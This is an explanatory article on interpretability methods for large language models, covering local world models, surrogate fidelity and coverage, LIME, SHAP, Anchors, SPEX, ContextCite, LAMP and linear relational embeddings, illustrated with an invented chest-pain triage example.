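# Extracting Small, Explainable Models of What a Large Language Model Knows

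## What a local world model is and what it means to extract one

A local world model is a small, readable model of how some part of the world works. It holds only within a limited range, such as one kind of question or one area of medicine. Researchers recover it from a large language model or build it with a language model's help. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Nobody can follow such a program from end to end, so researchers try to recover fragments that a person can read and check. A fragment may be a formula, a diagram, a map or a list of rules.

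Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort incoming messages into "urgent" and "wait". A patient writes that he is 34, has had chest pain since the morning and is sweating, and the language model answers "wait". A doctor asks why, and an engineer offers a short rule as the explanation: if the patient is under 40, chest pain can wait. The rule is easy to read, but it may still fail in three separate ways. It may misdescribe the language model, be bad medicine, or not apply to most of the messages the clinic receives.

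### From text to a prediction

The program cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two openly released models. The smaller has about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, and the larger has about 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

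Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic: every token yields a query, a key and a value, the layer compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and the resulting scores decide how much of each value to mix in. In this way the hidden state for "sweating" can pick up the fact that "chest pain" came earlier. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's list separately. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for the two additions, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole process as a running sum:

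h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

After the last layer, the program rescales the final token's hidden state and uses it to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

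The final step is simple enough to read. Call the rescaled last hidden state z, and let u(t) be the fixed list of numbers that the program uses to score token t. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that the softmax total cancels when one compares two answers:

log P(urgent) − log P(wait) = z · (u(urgent) − u(wait))

So the choice between the two words depends only on how far z lies along one fixed direction. The difficulty is explaining how 32 or 64 layers moved z to that position.

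Each layer transforms its input using numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, not an engineer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how training starts from random values, has the program guess the next word trillions of times, and adjusts the parameters after each guess to make the correct word slightly more likely. Anyone with access to the finished model can print every parameter and record every hidden state that a message produces. For a 50-token message, the smaller Olmo model computes about 6.5 million numbers in hidden states alone. None of these numbers is labeled, and the full record does not let a person predict the model's answer to the next message.

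The way language models organize their computation also makes them hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that they sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, that separate groups of components can do the same job, and that when researchers switch one part off, other parts sometimes take over its function. Studying the weights more closely would not solve this, so researchers usually look for a much smaller model that matches the network's behavior or structure within a domain narrow enough to check.

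### World models, and local ones

The phrase "world model" has several meanings. In cognitive science, it refers to the mental models people use to reason about things. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as causal abstractions of real entities and processes that preserve their structure. A street map, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a town but keeps which roads meet. Engineers who build AI agents often use the phrase to mean a predictor. The language world model of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a text generator that predicts what a computer environment will return after an agent's next action. It is itself a large neural network, and no easier to interpret than any other.

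For models hidden inside a network, the most exact definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let w be the state of the world, here the patient's actual condition. Let α(w) be the observation that reaches the network, here the typed message, and h(α(w)) the hidden states that the network computes from it. The network contains a world model if there is a simple readout r and a simple, humanly meaningful description φ such that

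r(h(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. Suppose φ(w) is whether the patient's heart is short of blood. The equation then requires that a simple calculation on the hidden states give the same answer as an examination of the patient.

Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate readout could work out the answer by itself, which would show nothing about the network. Li and colleagues add further conditions to rule out trivial findings. The fact should be harder to read from the raw input than from the network's internal values. It also should not simply restate the output, as "urgency" would in a program whose task is to print "urgent". To count as causal, the world model must also predict some aspect of the network's behavior, so that changing the internal value has a predictable effect on the answer.

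Their definition of a *local* world model requires the equation to hold only for some states of the world, such as patients with chest pain. They suspect that a local model is the most anyone can find in a general-purpose system. They also allow that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour. Researchers still dispute whether language models contain world models in any strong sense.

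Longar, Novak and Grobelnik (2024), in *Creating Local World Models using LLMs*, define local world models differently, as "small, context-specific representations of knowledge" that capture the relationships and rules of one domain or scenario. They gave a language model textbook chapters and had it write these models as programs in the logic language Prolog, without examining the inside of the network. Under both definitions, a local world model is small in scope and is meant to describe some part of the world. The term in its broad sense covers both, and it must also include models that are wrong. What a language model has learned about chest pain may be easy to read but medically mistaken, and a clinic would need to know that.

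### Four meanings of "local"

Papers on this subject use "local" for at least four kinds of limit.

A model can be local to one input and others close to it. The analyst slightly varies the 34-year-old's message and looks for a simple formula that matches the answers to all the variants. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses this sense of "local" in looking for regions where the relation between a language model's input and its answer is close to linear. The result depends heavily on what counts as a slight variation, because inserting "no" before "chest pain" adds only one token but changes the entire case.

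A local model can be narrower still, covering only one prompt. The analyst traces the internal steps that led from one message to the answer "wait", and the result is a diagram of that single run. The language model may have reached the same answer to another message through different steps.

A model can be local to one relation, such as that between a country and its capital, or between a drug and the condition it treats. In the drug example, the range includes prompts about any drug, but only one question about each drug.

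The widest scope for a local world model is a subject area, such as chest pain or a chapter on probability. The model then has to handle any question that arises in that area. Weir, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) aim for this scope in *From Models to Microtheories*, where they collect sets of sentences that express a language model's core knowledge of a topic.

Evidence for one of these senses does not support conclusions about another. A formula that fits every small variation of the 34-year-old's message may be useless for a message from a woman of 70, and a diagram of one run does not provide a general theory of cardiology.

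### Behaviour, computation and stated knowledge

Extracted models also differ in what they describe. One may describe the language model's input-output behaviour, such as which messages get "urgent" and which get "wait". For this, the analyst only needs to send messages and collect answers. Another may describe the internal computation, meaning the hidden states and the steps between them, which requires access to the weights. Chlenski and colleagues note that companies that sell access to their models give outsiders, at best, the probabilities of a handful of likely tokens, so most people can study the most widely used models only from outside. A third kind describes the knowledge the language model can state when asked.

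These three do not always go together. Behaviour alone does not show what produces it. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing anything one would call a model of the game. In 2023, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten tries, but when they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it chose the wrong arrangement eight times out of ten. The ten correct answers were therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had a stable picture of balls and boxes. Current models are far stronger, but the same caution applies to inferring what they know from their answers.

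Stated knowledge has its own weakness, since a statement is one more output. If asked about chest pain in general, the clinic's language model might well write that pain with sweating needs immediate attention at any age, but it could still answer "wait" to 34-year-old patients with those symptoms. The statement shows what the language model can state, but somebody still has to test whether it is connected to how the program sorts messages.

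### Surrogates, fidelity, coverage and truth

A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one is a surrogate. The appeal, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts it, is that a user can reason directly with the surrogate instead of querying the original. Write f for the language model, g for the surrogate and N for the neighbourhood, the set of inputs for which g is supposed to hold. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give the standard recipe, which in words is to choose, from some family of readable models, the g that minimises

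(mismatch between f and g on N) + (penalty for the complexity of g)

The engineer's rule is a surrogate with a single condition, and N is the set of chest-pain messages from patients under 40.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the language model. Many papers call it faithfulness. Its simplest form is output fidelity, a count of matching answers:

output fidelity = (cases in N where g and f agree) ÷ (cases in N)

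When the output is a number, such as the probability of "urgent", Yao and colleagues instead use a local R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the surrogate does no better than always guessing the average. Both measures describe only the tested inputs. The 2026 survey on combinatorial optimization contrasts this sampled fidelity with exact equivalence, where g and f agree on every input in the domain. Exact equivalence usually can't be checked for free text because nobody can list every possible input.

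Truth is a matter between the surrogate and the world, and the language model does not enter into it:

truth = (cases in N where g gives the correct answer) ÷ (cases in N)

Coverage measures reach. Yao and colleagues define it as the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit. For a rule with only two possible answers, that comes to

coverage = (cases in N where g and f agree) ÷ (all test cases)

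Suppose the clinic takes 1,000 old messages about chest pain, runs the language model on each and has a panel of clinicians record the right answer. The engineer proposes three rules. All the counts in this example are invented.

| Rule | Messages in range | Same answer as the language model | Same answer as the clinicians | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40: wait | 400 | 380 (95%) | 160 (40%) | 38% |
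| Sweating: urgent | 300 | 174 (58%) | 294 (98%) | 17.4% |
| Over 60, sweating, pain spreading to the left arm: urgent | 8 | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 0.8% |

The first rule is faithful to the language model but false, so it would be dangerous as medical advice. That combination makes it the most useful of the three to an inspector. The rule agrees with the language model on 380 of the 400 messages but is right about only 160, so the language model must be wrong on at least 220. Real systems have had similar faults. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions that relied on a shortcut in the photographs, so an accurate explanation of the network would have been false about cancer.

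The second rule is medically true but unfaithful to the program. A reader who checks it against medical knowledge, as a doctor would, will accept it and come away with a wrong idea of the program. The rule does not match the program on 126 messages. If all of them came from patients under 40, the rule would mislead readers about patients like the 34-year-old man.

The third rule is true and faithful, but it leaves 992 messages unexplained, so nobody could certify the system based on it. The rule could still be useful, because the eight patients it covers may be the ones in most danger, and a plain count treats a heart attack and a pulled muscle as equally important.

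Even 95 per cent agreement leaves open whether the rule has found the reason for the answers. Younger patients may write more casually, and the language model may be responding to the style. One check is to change "34" to "64" in the message and leave everything else alone. If the answer is still "wait", age was probably not what decided it. Chlenski and colleagues, whose surrogates are other language models rather than short rules, keep this kind of agreement, about which parts of the input matter, apart from agreement on answers, and they treat agreement about internals as a further level again. For that last level the analyst makes an intervention inside the network, for example by altering the hidden states that carry the patient's age, and compares the result with what the proposed explanation predicts:

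mechanistic fidelity = (interventions whose effect the explanation predicts correctly) ÷ (interventions tried)

The engineer's rule makes no prediction here because it relates messages to answers without describing the steps in between. Testing mechanistic fidelity would first require a fuller proposal that specifies where in the network the patient's age is supposed to have its effect.

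## Fitting a simple model around a single answer

An analyst who can only send messages to a language model and read the replies can still build a surrogate for a single answer. The analyst changes the input slightly, asks again, and repeats this many times, then fits a simple formula or rule that predicts the reply from the change. Nearly all methods of this kind follow these steps. They differ mainly in what they change, which may be single words, passages of text, or the reasons the language model gives for its answer.

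A second message to the clinic comes from a woman of 70 who mentions chest pain and sweating, and the language model marks it "urgent". An analyst deletes one phrase, then the other, then both, and records the probability of "urgent" each time. The numbers are invented.

| Phrases left in the message | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| "chest pain" and "sweating" | 90% |
| "chest pain" only | 30% |
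| "sweating" only | 20% |
| neither | 10% |

### Weights for single words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known version of the recipe. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016 for any classifier. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes its steps. LIME makes random changes to the input and gives each changed version a weight that falls with its distance from the original. As with any surrogate, it then picks the readable model g with the smallest sum of mismatch and complexity penalty, but it multiplies each version's mismatch by that version's weight. A typical weighting is exp(−distance²/σ²), which falls smoothly with no cutoff at a rate set by the width σ, chosen by the analyst.

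The simple model g is usually linear. If all four versions of the woman's message count equally, the best fit starts at −2.5 and adds 45 points for "chest pain" and 35 for "sweating". If each deleted phrase halves a version's weight, the best fit to the same four replies adds about 53 and 43 points instead. The difference comes entirely from how the analyst chose to weight versions by their nearness to the original message.

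LIME's default width for an input with n features is ¾√n, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too wide to be local. They drew samples closer to the case being explained and replaced the straight line with one that can bend. Across five data sets, the average prediction error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. They tested conventional classifiers on tables of medical, wine and credit data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models.

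SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the phrases to the message one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the answer, and averages those changes over all possible orders. "Chest pain" adds 20 points when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45. "Sweating" adds 10 or 60, so its value is 35. The two values sum to 80, the difference between the answers to the empty message and the full one. With two phrases, SHAP gives the same values as the equally weighted linear fit, but on longer texts the two methods generally differ.

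Deleting words can also produce text unlike anything in the language model's training data, and the reply may then reflect that unfamiliarity more than the loss of the word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reviews several ways of blanking out an input and finds a weakness in each. It instead replaces the word with a placeholder, which in "He is a green hand" would mark the place where "green" was. A placeholder removes the word's meaning cleanly only if the language model has learned to treat it as a gap.

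Anchors, a 2018 method by the three authors of LIME, produces an if-then rule instead of weights. It looks for conditions that hold the answer in place while the rest of the input varies, and it scores each candidate rule in two ways:

precision = (variants that meet the conditions and get the original answer) ÷ (variants that meet the conditions)

coverage = (variants that meet the conditions) ÷ (all variants)

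Suppose the analyst generates 1,000 variants of the woman's message. The rule "chest pain and sweating means urgent" applies to 250 of them, and the language model answers "urgent" to 225 of those, so the rule has a precision of 90 per cent and a coverage of 25 per cent. The usual threshold for precision is 95 per cent, so the search adds a condition, "over 60". The longer rule applies to 120 variants and matches the model's answer on 117, which gives a precision of 97.5 per cent and a coverage of 12 per cent. Among the rules that pass the threshold, Anchors chooses the one with the widest coverage. Its coverage measure includes every variant that a rule applies to, even those where the model answers differently. The stricter measure used for the clinic's rules counts only the matches, so the longer rule's coverage would be 11.7 per cent.

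### Combinations of words

In the table of replies, "chest pain" alone raises the probability by 20 points and "sweating" alone by 10, but together they raise it by 80. The extra 50 points come from the combination, which a list of separate weights cannot represent. The linear fit spreads those 50 points over the two phrases, so it predicts 42.5 per cent for a message with only "chest pain", where the language model gave 30.

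Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give an example from film reviews, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that weigh words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment each, although only the pair is positive. Deleting "never" alone turns the language model's verdict negative. Their method therefore fits a surrogate with a term for each combination that matters:

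f(S) = sum over groups T of (−1)^|T∩S| · F(T)

S is the set of phrases left in the text, and |T∩S| is the number of phrases from group T that remain. Each F(T) is a fixed number, added when that count is even and subtracted when it is odd. For the woman's message, the four numbers are 37.5 for the empty group, −22.5 for "chest pain", −17.5 for "sweating" and 12.5 for the pair. With both phrases present, the two single-phrase terms change sign and the sum is 37.5 + 22.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 90. The formula also reproduces the other three replies exactly. Without the term for the pair, it is off by 12.5 points on every reply, and R² falls from 1 to 0.84.

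A text with n words has 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to try. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few groups matter and that these are small. Even so, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls to the language model for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by also using the fact that when a group of three words matters, the pairs and single words inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one member from a strongest group were also among the strongest.

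ProxySPEX first blanks out random sets of words and records the language model's output for each. For 64 sentences, Butler and colleagues used between 768 and 3,072 such versions. ProxySPEX then trains gradient-boosted trees on these records. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the ones before it, and together they pick up nested combinations quickly. There are too many trees to read, but an exact calculation converts them into the F(T) numbers above. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest of these numbers, and about 200 were enough to match the full set in two of the tasks. It then uses regression to adjust the kept numbers to the recorded outputs, if doing so improves the fit.

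On 1,000 fresh versions of each input, the surrogate matched the original model about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear fit. The linear fit stopped improving as the number of calls grew, which suggests that it lacked the right terms rather than enough data. The tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The method also depends on important combinations having important parts, and Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse when they don't.

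These surrogates are also less local than they appear. Each word has a 50% chance of being removed, so almost every version of a 300-word review is missing between 120 and 180 words. A high R² shows that the surrogate predicts the model's replies to reviews with about half their words missing, but it is little evidence that the surrogate can predict the reply when someone changes one adjective.

Combinations can still show something that single weights do not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley rolls *away* from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever is pointless in this version, but GPT-4o mini rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences were harmful in combination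 with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was answering the famous original puzzle. That interpretation fits the evidence, although the surrogate shows only which words acted together.

### Passages of context

Many language models now answer from documents in the prompt, such as search results or, at the clinic, a treatment guideline. Varying whole sentences instead of words keeps the number of parts manageable. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME in this way to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named the general task "context attribution". It looks for the text that caused the language model to write a statement, including text it misread, whereas an ordinary citation points to text that supports the statement.

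ContextCite keeps or drops each sentence at random and computes the probability p that the language model would write its original response from what remains. It then converts p to log(p/(1−p)), because a probability stops at 0 and 1 while a straight line does not. With v for the list of ones and zeros that records which sentences stayed, and y for the converted probability, it chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

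sum of (y − b − w·v)² + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term, the Lasso penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is why ContextCite needs few calls. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried only 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 replies, but the Lasso can when only a few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

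The method predicts the effect of removals well. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested it on three sets of documents and three open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.77 to 0.97. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential passage more than 95 per cent of the time. However, *TracLLM* (2025), which describes ContextCite as LIME with equal weights for all versions, reports that ContextCite is weaker at tracing answers through long contexts.

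A low weight is harder to interpret than a high one. If the prompt includes a guideline on chest pain that the language model already learned in training, deleting the guideline can leave the answer unchanged. The guideline's weight is then near zero, even though the answer follows it exactly. Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with three passages from one collection of texts and three from another. Then they trained the language models further on the first collection only and ran four attribution methods before and after. The rankings of the passages agreed poorly, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the same order. When they adapted the scores to tell known passages from new ones, no method did appreciably better than chance.

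They conclude that the methods attribute unfaithfully. That seems too harsh for the question ContextCite was built to answer. If the language model no longer depends on a passage, removing it has no effect, so a causal score should fall. The low score is not evidence that the passage is irrelevant or that the answer lacks support.

Measuring the effect of each part of the prompt directly takes one call per part, and surrogates need fewer calls but don't guarantee accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that √(log(1/ε))/ε calls, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate the effect of removing each part to within an error proportional to ε. This number does not grow with the length of the prompt, and they proved that no method in their setting can do better. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as parts of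 the prompt gradually fade out, and the calls require access to the inside of the language model. Even exact measurements of single removals can miss important parts. If two sentences carry the same fact, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

Outsiders usually cannot find out how likely a commercial model's old response would be under a new prompt. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids the problem by having a smaller open model score the commercial model's response. The resulting weights describe the smaller model, so they explain the commercial one only to the extent that the two react alike to the same deletions.

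### Reasons that the language model gives

Weights on single words are of limited use to a doctor, who reasons in terms of findings and their importance. LAMP (Local Attribution Mapping Probe), by Chen and colleagues, uses the language model's stated reasons as the quantities to vary. It needs no access to internal values or token probabilities, because the model writes its probability in the reply.

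The procedure for a film review, where the question is whether the review is positive, runs as follows:

1. Ask for the probability that the review is positive, with five factors behind the answer and an importance weight for each. Repeat ten times to collect 50 factors.
2. Have the language model condense the 50 factors into five, then ask it to weigh those five. Call the resulting list of weights w₀.
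3. Add a random amount between −δ and δ to every weight.
4. Show the language model the same review with the altered weights and ask for a new probability. Do this 50 times.
5. Fit a linear formula, new probability ≈ constant + β·(change in weights).

Each number in β estimates how strongly one stated reason affects the answer. If "dull plot" has a large weight in the explanation but a β near zero, that reason has little connection with the stated probability.

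The radius δ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With a wide radius the true relation may bend, so a straight line misses it. With a narrow one, few samples fall inside and noise in the replies swamps the slope. Chen and colleagues' analysis leads to this approximation for the total squared error:

error(δ) ≈ ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

H describes how sharply the relation curves, σ² is the noise in the replies, n is the number of samples and d the number of factors. Doubling δ makes the curvature term 16 times as large. Halving it with five factors leaves only one sample in 32 inside the neighbourhood. The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, at

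δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d))

With d = 5, n = 50, σ² = 0.01 and ‖H‖² = 1, the fraction is 0.45/50 = 0.009, and its ninth root, the radius, is about 0.59. If importance runs from 0 to 1, this radius is very wide, since a weight of 0.5 could move past either end of the scale. Making a hundred times as many calls would only reduce it to about 0.36. The formula is also approximate, because Chen and colleagues took the noise term from a simpler fit that only averages nearby replies. A strict bound on the curvature term also needs an extra factor of d, which reduces the radius in this example to about 0.50. Discarding samples outside the calculated radius still raised R² by between 0.01 and 0.16.

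They tested four commercial models, all since superseded, on film reviews, on prompts that look harmful but may be harmless, and on hateful comments. The table gives R² for LAMP's fit, followed by errors from a separate test on rewritten texts. In that test, a language model rewrote each text to strengthen or weaken some factors, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging". The model under study then gave a probability and factor weights for the new text, and the surrogate predicted the probability from the weights. The error is the squared difference between the two probabilities.

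| Texts and model | R² (LAMP) | Error: LAMP | Error: SHAP | Error: LIME | Error: always guess 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.361 | 0.173 |
| Film reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.721 | 0.228 |
| Film reviews, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.572 | 0.116 |
| Film reviews, Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.617 | 0.167 |
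| Seemingly harmful prompts, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.38 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.424 | 0.142 |
| Seemingly harmful prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.246 | 0.242 | – |
| Seemingly harmful prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.21 | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.263 | 0.117 |
| Seemingly harmful prompts, Mistral Large | 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.126 | 0.394 | 0.147 |
| Hateful comments, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.305 | 0.173 |
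| Hateful comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.072 | 0.172 | 0.149 | 0.230 |
| Hateful comments, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.129 | 0.192 |
| Hateful comments, Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.173 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

The dash replaces a published value of 0.3646, which must be a misprint, because a guess of 0.5 cannot have a squared error above 0.25.

The R² values are low. Even the best fit leaves more than half of the variation in the replies unexplained, and the worst leaves 84 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to flatness rather than curvature, because changing the weights hardly moves a language model's answer when the model is nearly certain, and most of the remaining variation is noise. Their results partly support this. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, R² was 0.59 for mid-range probabilities and 0.39 near the extremes. A statistical test also failed to reject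 linearity for 466 of 529 surrogates, but with only 50 noisy replies per surrogate, the test could easily miss a curve.

On the rewritten texts, LAMP had a lower error than LIME and the constant guess in every case, and a lower error than SHAP in ten of twelve. It also beat a random guess and a guess based on the surrogate's constant alone. But the comparison put LIME at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues fitted LIME by ordinary regression to 50 versions of each text, with one coefficient per word, so a 200-word review had four times as many unknowns as replies. ContextCite's penalty is designed for this situation. Each method also guided its own rewrites, so the methods were not all tested on the same texts.

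A deeper objection is that LAMP may not measure how the language model originally read the review. The fitting stage keeps the review fixed and changes only the numbers beside the factors, which appear in the prompt. The language model could simply do arithmetic on those numbers, lowering the probability whenever "dull plot" gets a larger weight. The surrogate would then recover only that arithmetic.

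The low R² counts against the extreme version of this objection, since a language model that merely added up the weights would produce a nearly perfect linear fit. The rewriting test also weakens the objection, because it changes the words. The problem remains, though, because the same language model supplies both the surrogate's weights and the probability the surrogate has to predict. A language model that first produced a probability and then wrote weights to match it would do well on this test. A sharper control would keep the factors and weights but swap in a different review, or leave the review out. If the slopes stayed the same, they would reflect the numbers in the prompt rather than the review. The current evidence shows that these language models' stated reasons and probabilities tend to vary together, but not that the reasons produced the original answer.

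Chen and colleagues also applied LAMP to 13 published gastroenterology cases. Three specialists, who did not know the diagnoses, judged how each finding bore on the possible diagnoses, and Chen and colleagues compared these judgments with the directions of LAMP's slopes. Agreement was 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.645 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.624 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.461 for Mistral Large. The specialists agreed with one another at 0.635. Because two models scored above that figure, Chen and colleagues infer that the models' outputs are "at least as factually valid as the physicians' own judgments".

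That does not follow, because with only 13 cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku's lead of 0.01 could easily be chance, and two of the four models fell below the specialists. More importantly, a model can agree with doctors more than they agree with each other and still be right less often. Suppose each of ten findings points for or against a diagnosis, and a textbook is wrong about six of them. Three doctors each follow the textbook on eight findings and correct it on two, with no overlap between their corrections. Any two doctors then agree on six findings, and each doctor is right about six. A language model that copies the textbook agrees with every doctor on eight findings but is right about only four. Its agreement is higher because it repeats the conventional opinion without any of the doctors' corrections. The published cases come with known diagnoses, so comparing the language models' conclusions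 with those would test directly whether the models are right.

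## Linear formulas for facts and outputs inside the model

The surrogates described so far are estimated from a language model's replies. An analyst with the weights can calculate a linear formula directly, because the weights determine exactly how fast each output number changes when a number inside the model changes.

### Slopes and Jacobians

The calculation uses first-order approximation, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point. The line is accurate near that point and gets less accurate with distance. For example, f(x) = x² has a value of 9 and a slope of 6 at x = 3. At x = 3.1, the line gives 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At x = 5, the line gives 21, and the true value is 25.

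A hidden state is a long list of numbers, so a single slope is not enough. The Jacobian is the table of all the slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i rises as input number j rises. Between two hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, the table has about 16.8 million entries. Software computes them with the same calculus that adjusts the weights during training, so the analyst needs no random variants of the input. With J for the Jacobian at a point s₀, the approximation is

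f(s) ≈ f(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

### A formula for one relation

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for one formula of this kind that would give a language model's answer to the same question about any subject. They called the formula a linear relational embedding, after a scheme Paccanaro and Hinton published in 2001.

In the prompt "The capital of France is", let s be the hidden state of "France" at a middle layer. Let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the program scores the next token. The function f stands for everything the program does between the two. Near France, f is close to a straight line. Italy has a slightly different line, and so does every other country. Averaging the lines for a few reference subjects s₁, s₂ and so on gives a single formula:

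o ≈ Ws + b, where W = average of Jᵢ and b = average of (f(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Used as it stands, this formula tends to return the same answer for every subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show why by splitting it into two parts and multiplying the second by a number β:

o ≈ βWs + b(β) = average of f(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

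The first part, which the paper calls the anchor, is the average output for the reference subjects. Only the second part depends on the subject s, and at β = 1 it is usually too small to change which token ranks first.

An example with invented values and two-number hidden states shows the effect. The relation is the sport an athlete plays, and the two numbers in o are the scores for "basketball" and "tennis".

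| Reference subject | s | f(s) | Rows of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | (2, 0) | (8.6, 3.4) | (0.4, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Roger Federer | (0, 2) | (5.4, 6.6) | (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.4) |

The anchor is the average of the two outputs, (7, 5), in which basketball scores higher than tennis. Averaging the Jacobians gives W the rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3). For Serena Williams, s = (0, 3), so Ws is (−0.3, 0.9). Subtracting the average of Jᵢsᵢ, which is (0.3, 0.3), leaves (−0.6, 0.6). The formula gives (6.4, 5.6) with β = 1, so the answer is still basketball, but (4.6, 7.4) with β = 4, which changes the answer to tennis.

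The 4 comes from the reference subjects. Going from James to Federer changes the real output by (−3.2, 3.2), but W predicts a change of only (−0.8, 0.8). Hernandez and colleagues found the same shortfall in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The averaged slopes underestimated the real change between subjects by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capitals. They attribute this to the network's rescaling of hidden states, which discards changes in size, so W can have the right direction but the wrong length. They chose β = 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised the average output fidelity from 0.43 to 0.59. Their version keeps the b from β = 1, while Rohweder and colleagues recalculate b so that β stretches only the differences between subjects.

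### How often the formula works

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, building each formula from eight examples. They scored it only on facts that GPT-J got right, so whenever a formula matched the model's answer, it was also correct. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. GPT-J could name dozens of companies' chief executives correctly, but no linear method matched it on more than 6 per cent of them, so the model must find those names in some other way.

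Applying W to the numbers that represent "France" before the first layer worked badly. This suggests that the early layers add facts about the subject to its hidden state, and that the formula describes how later layers read those facts. The formula also fails when the hidden state comes from too late a layer. For athletes' sports, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word.

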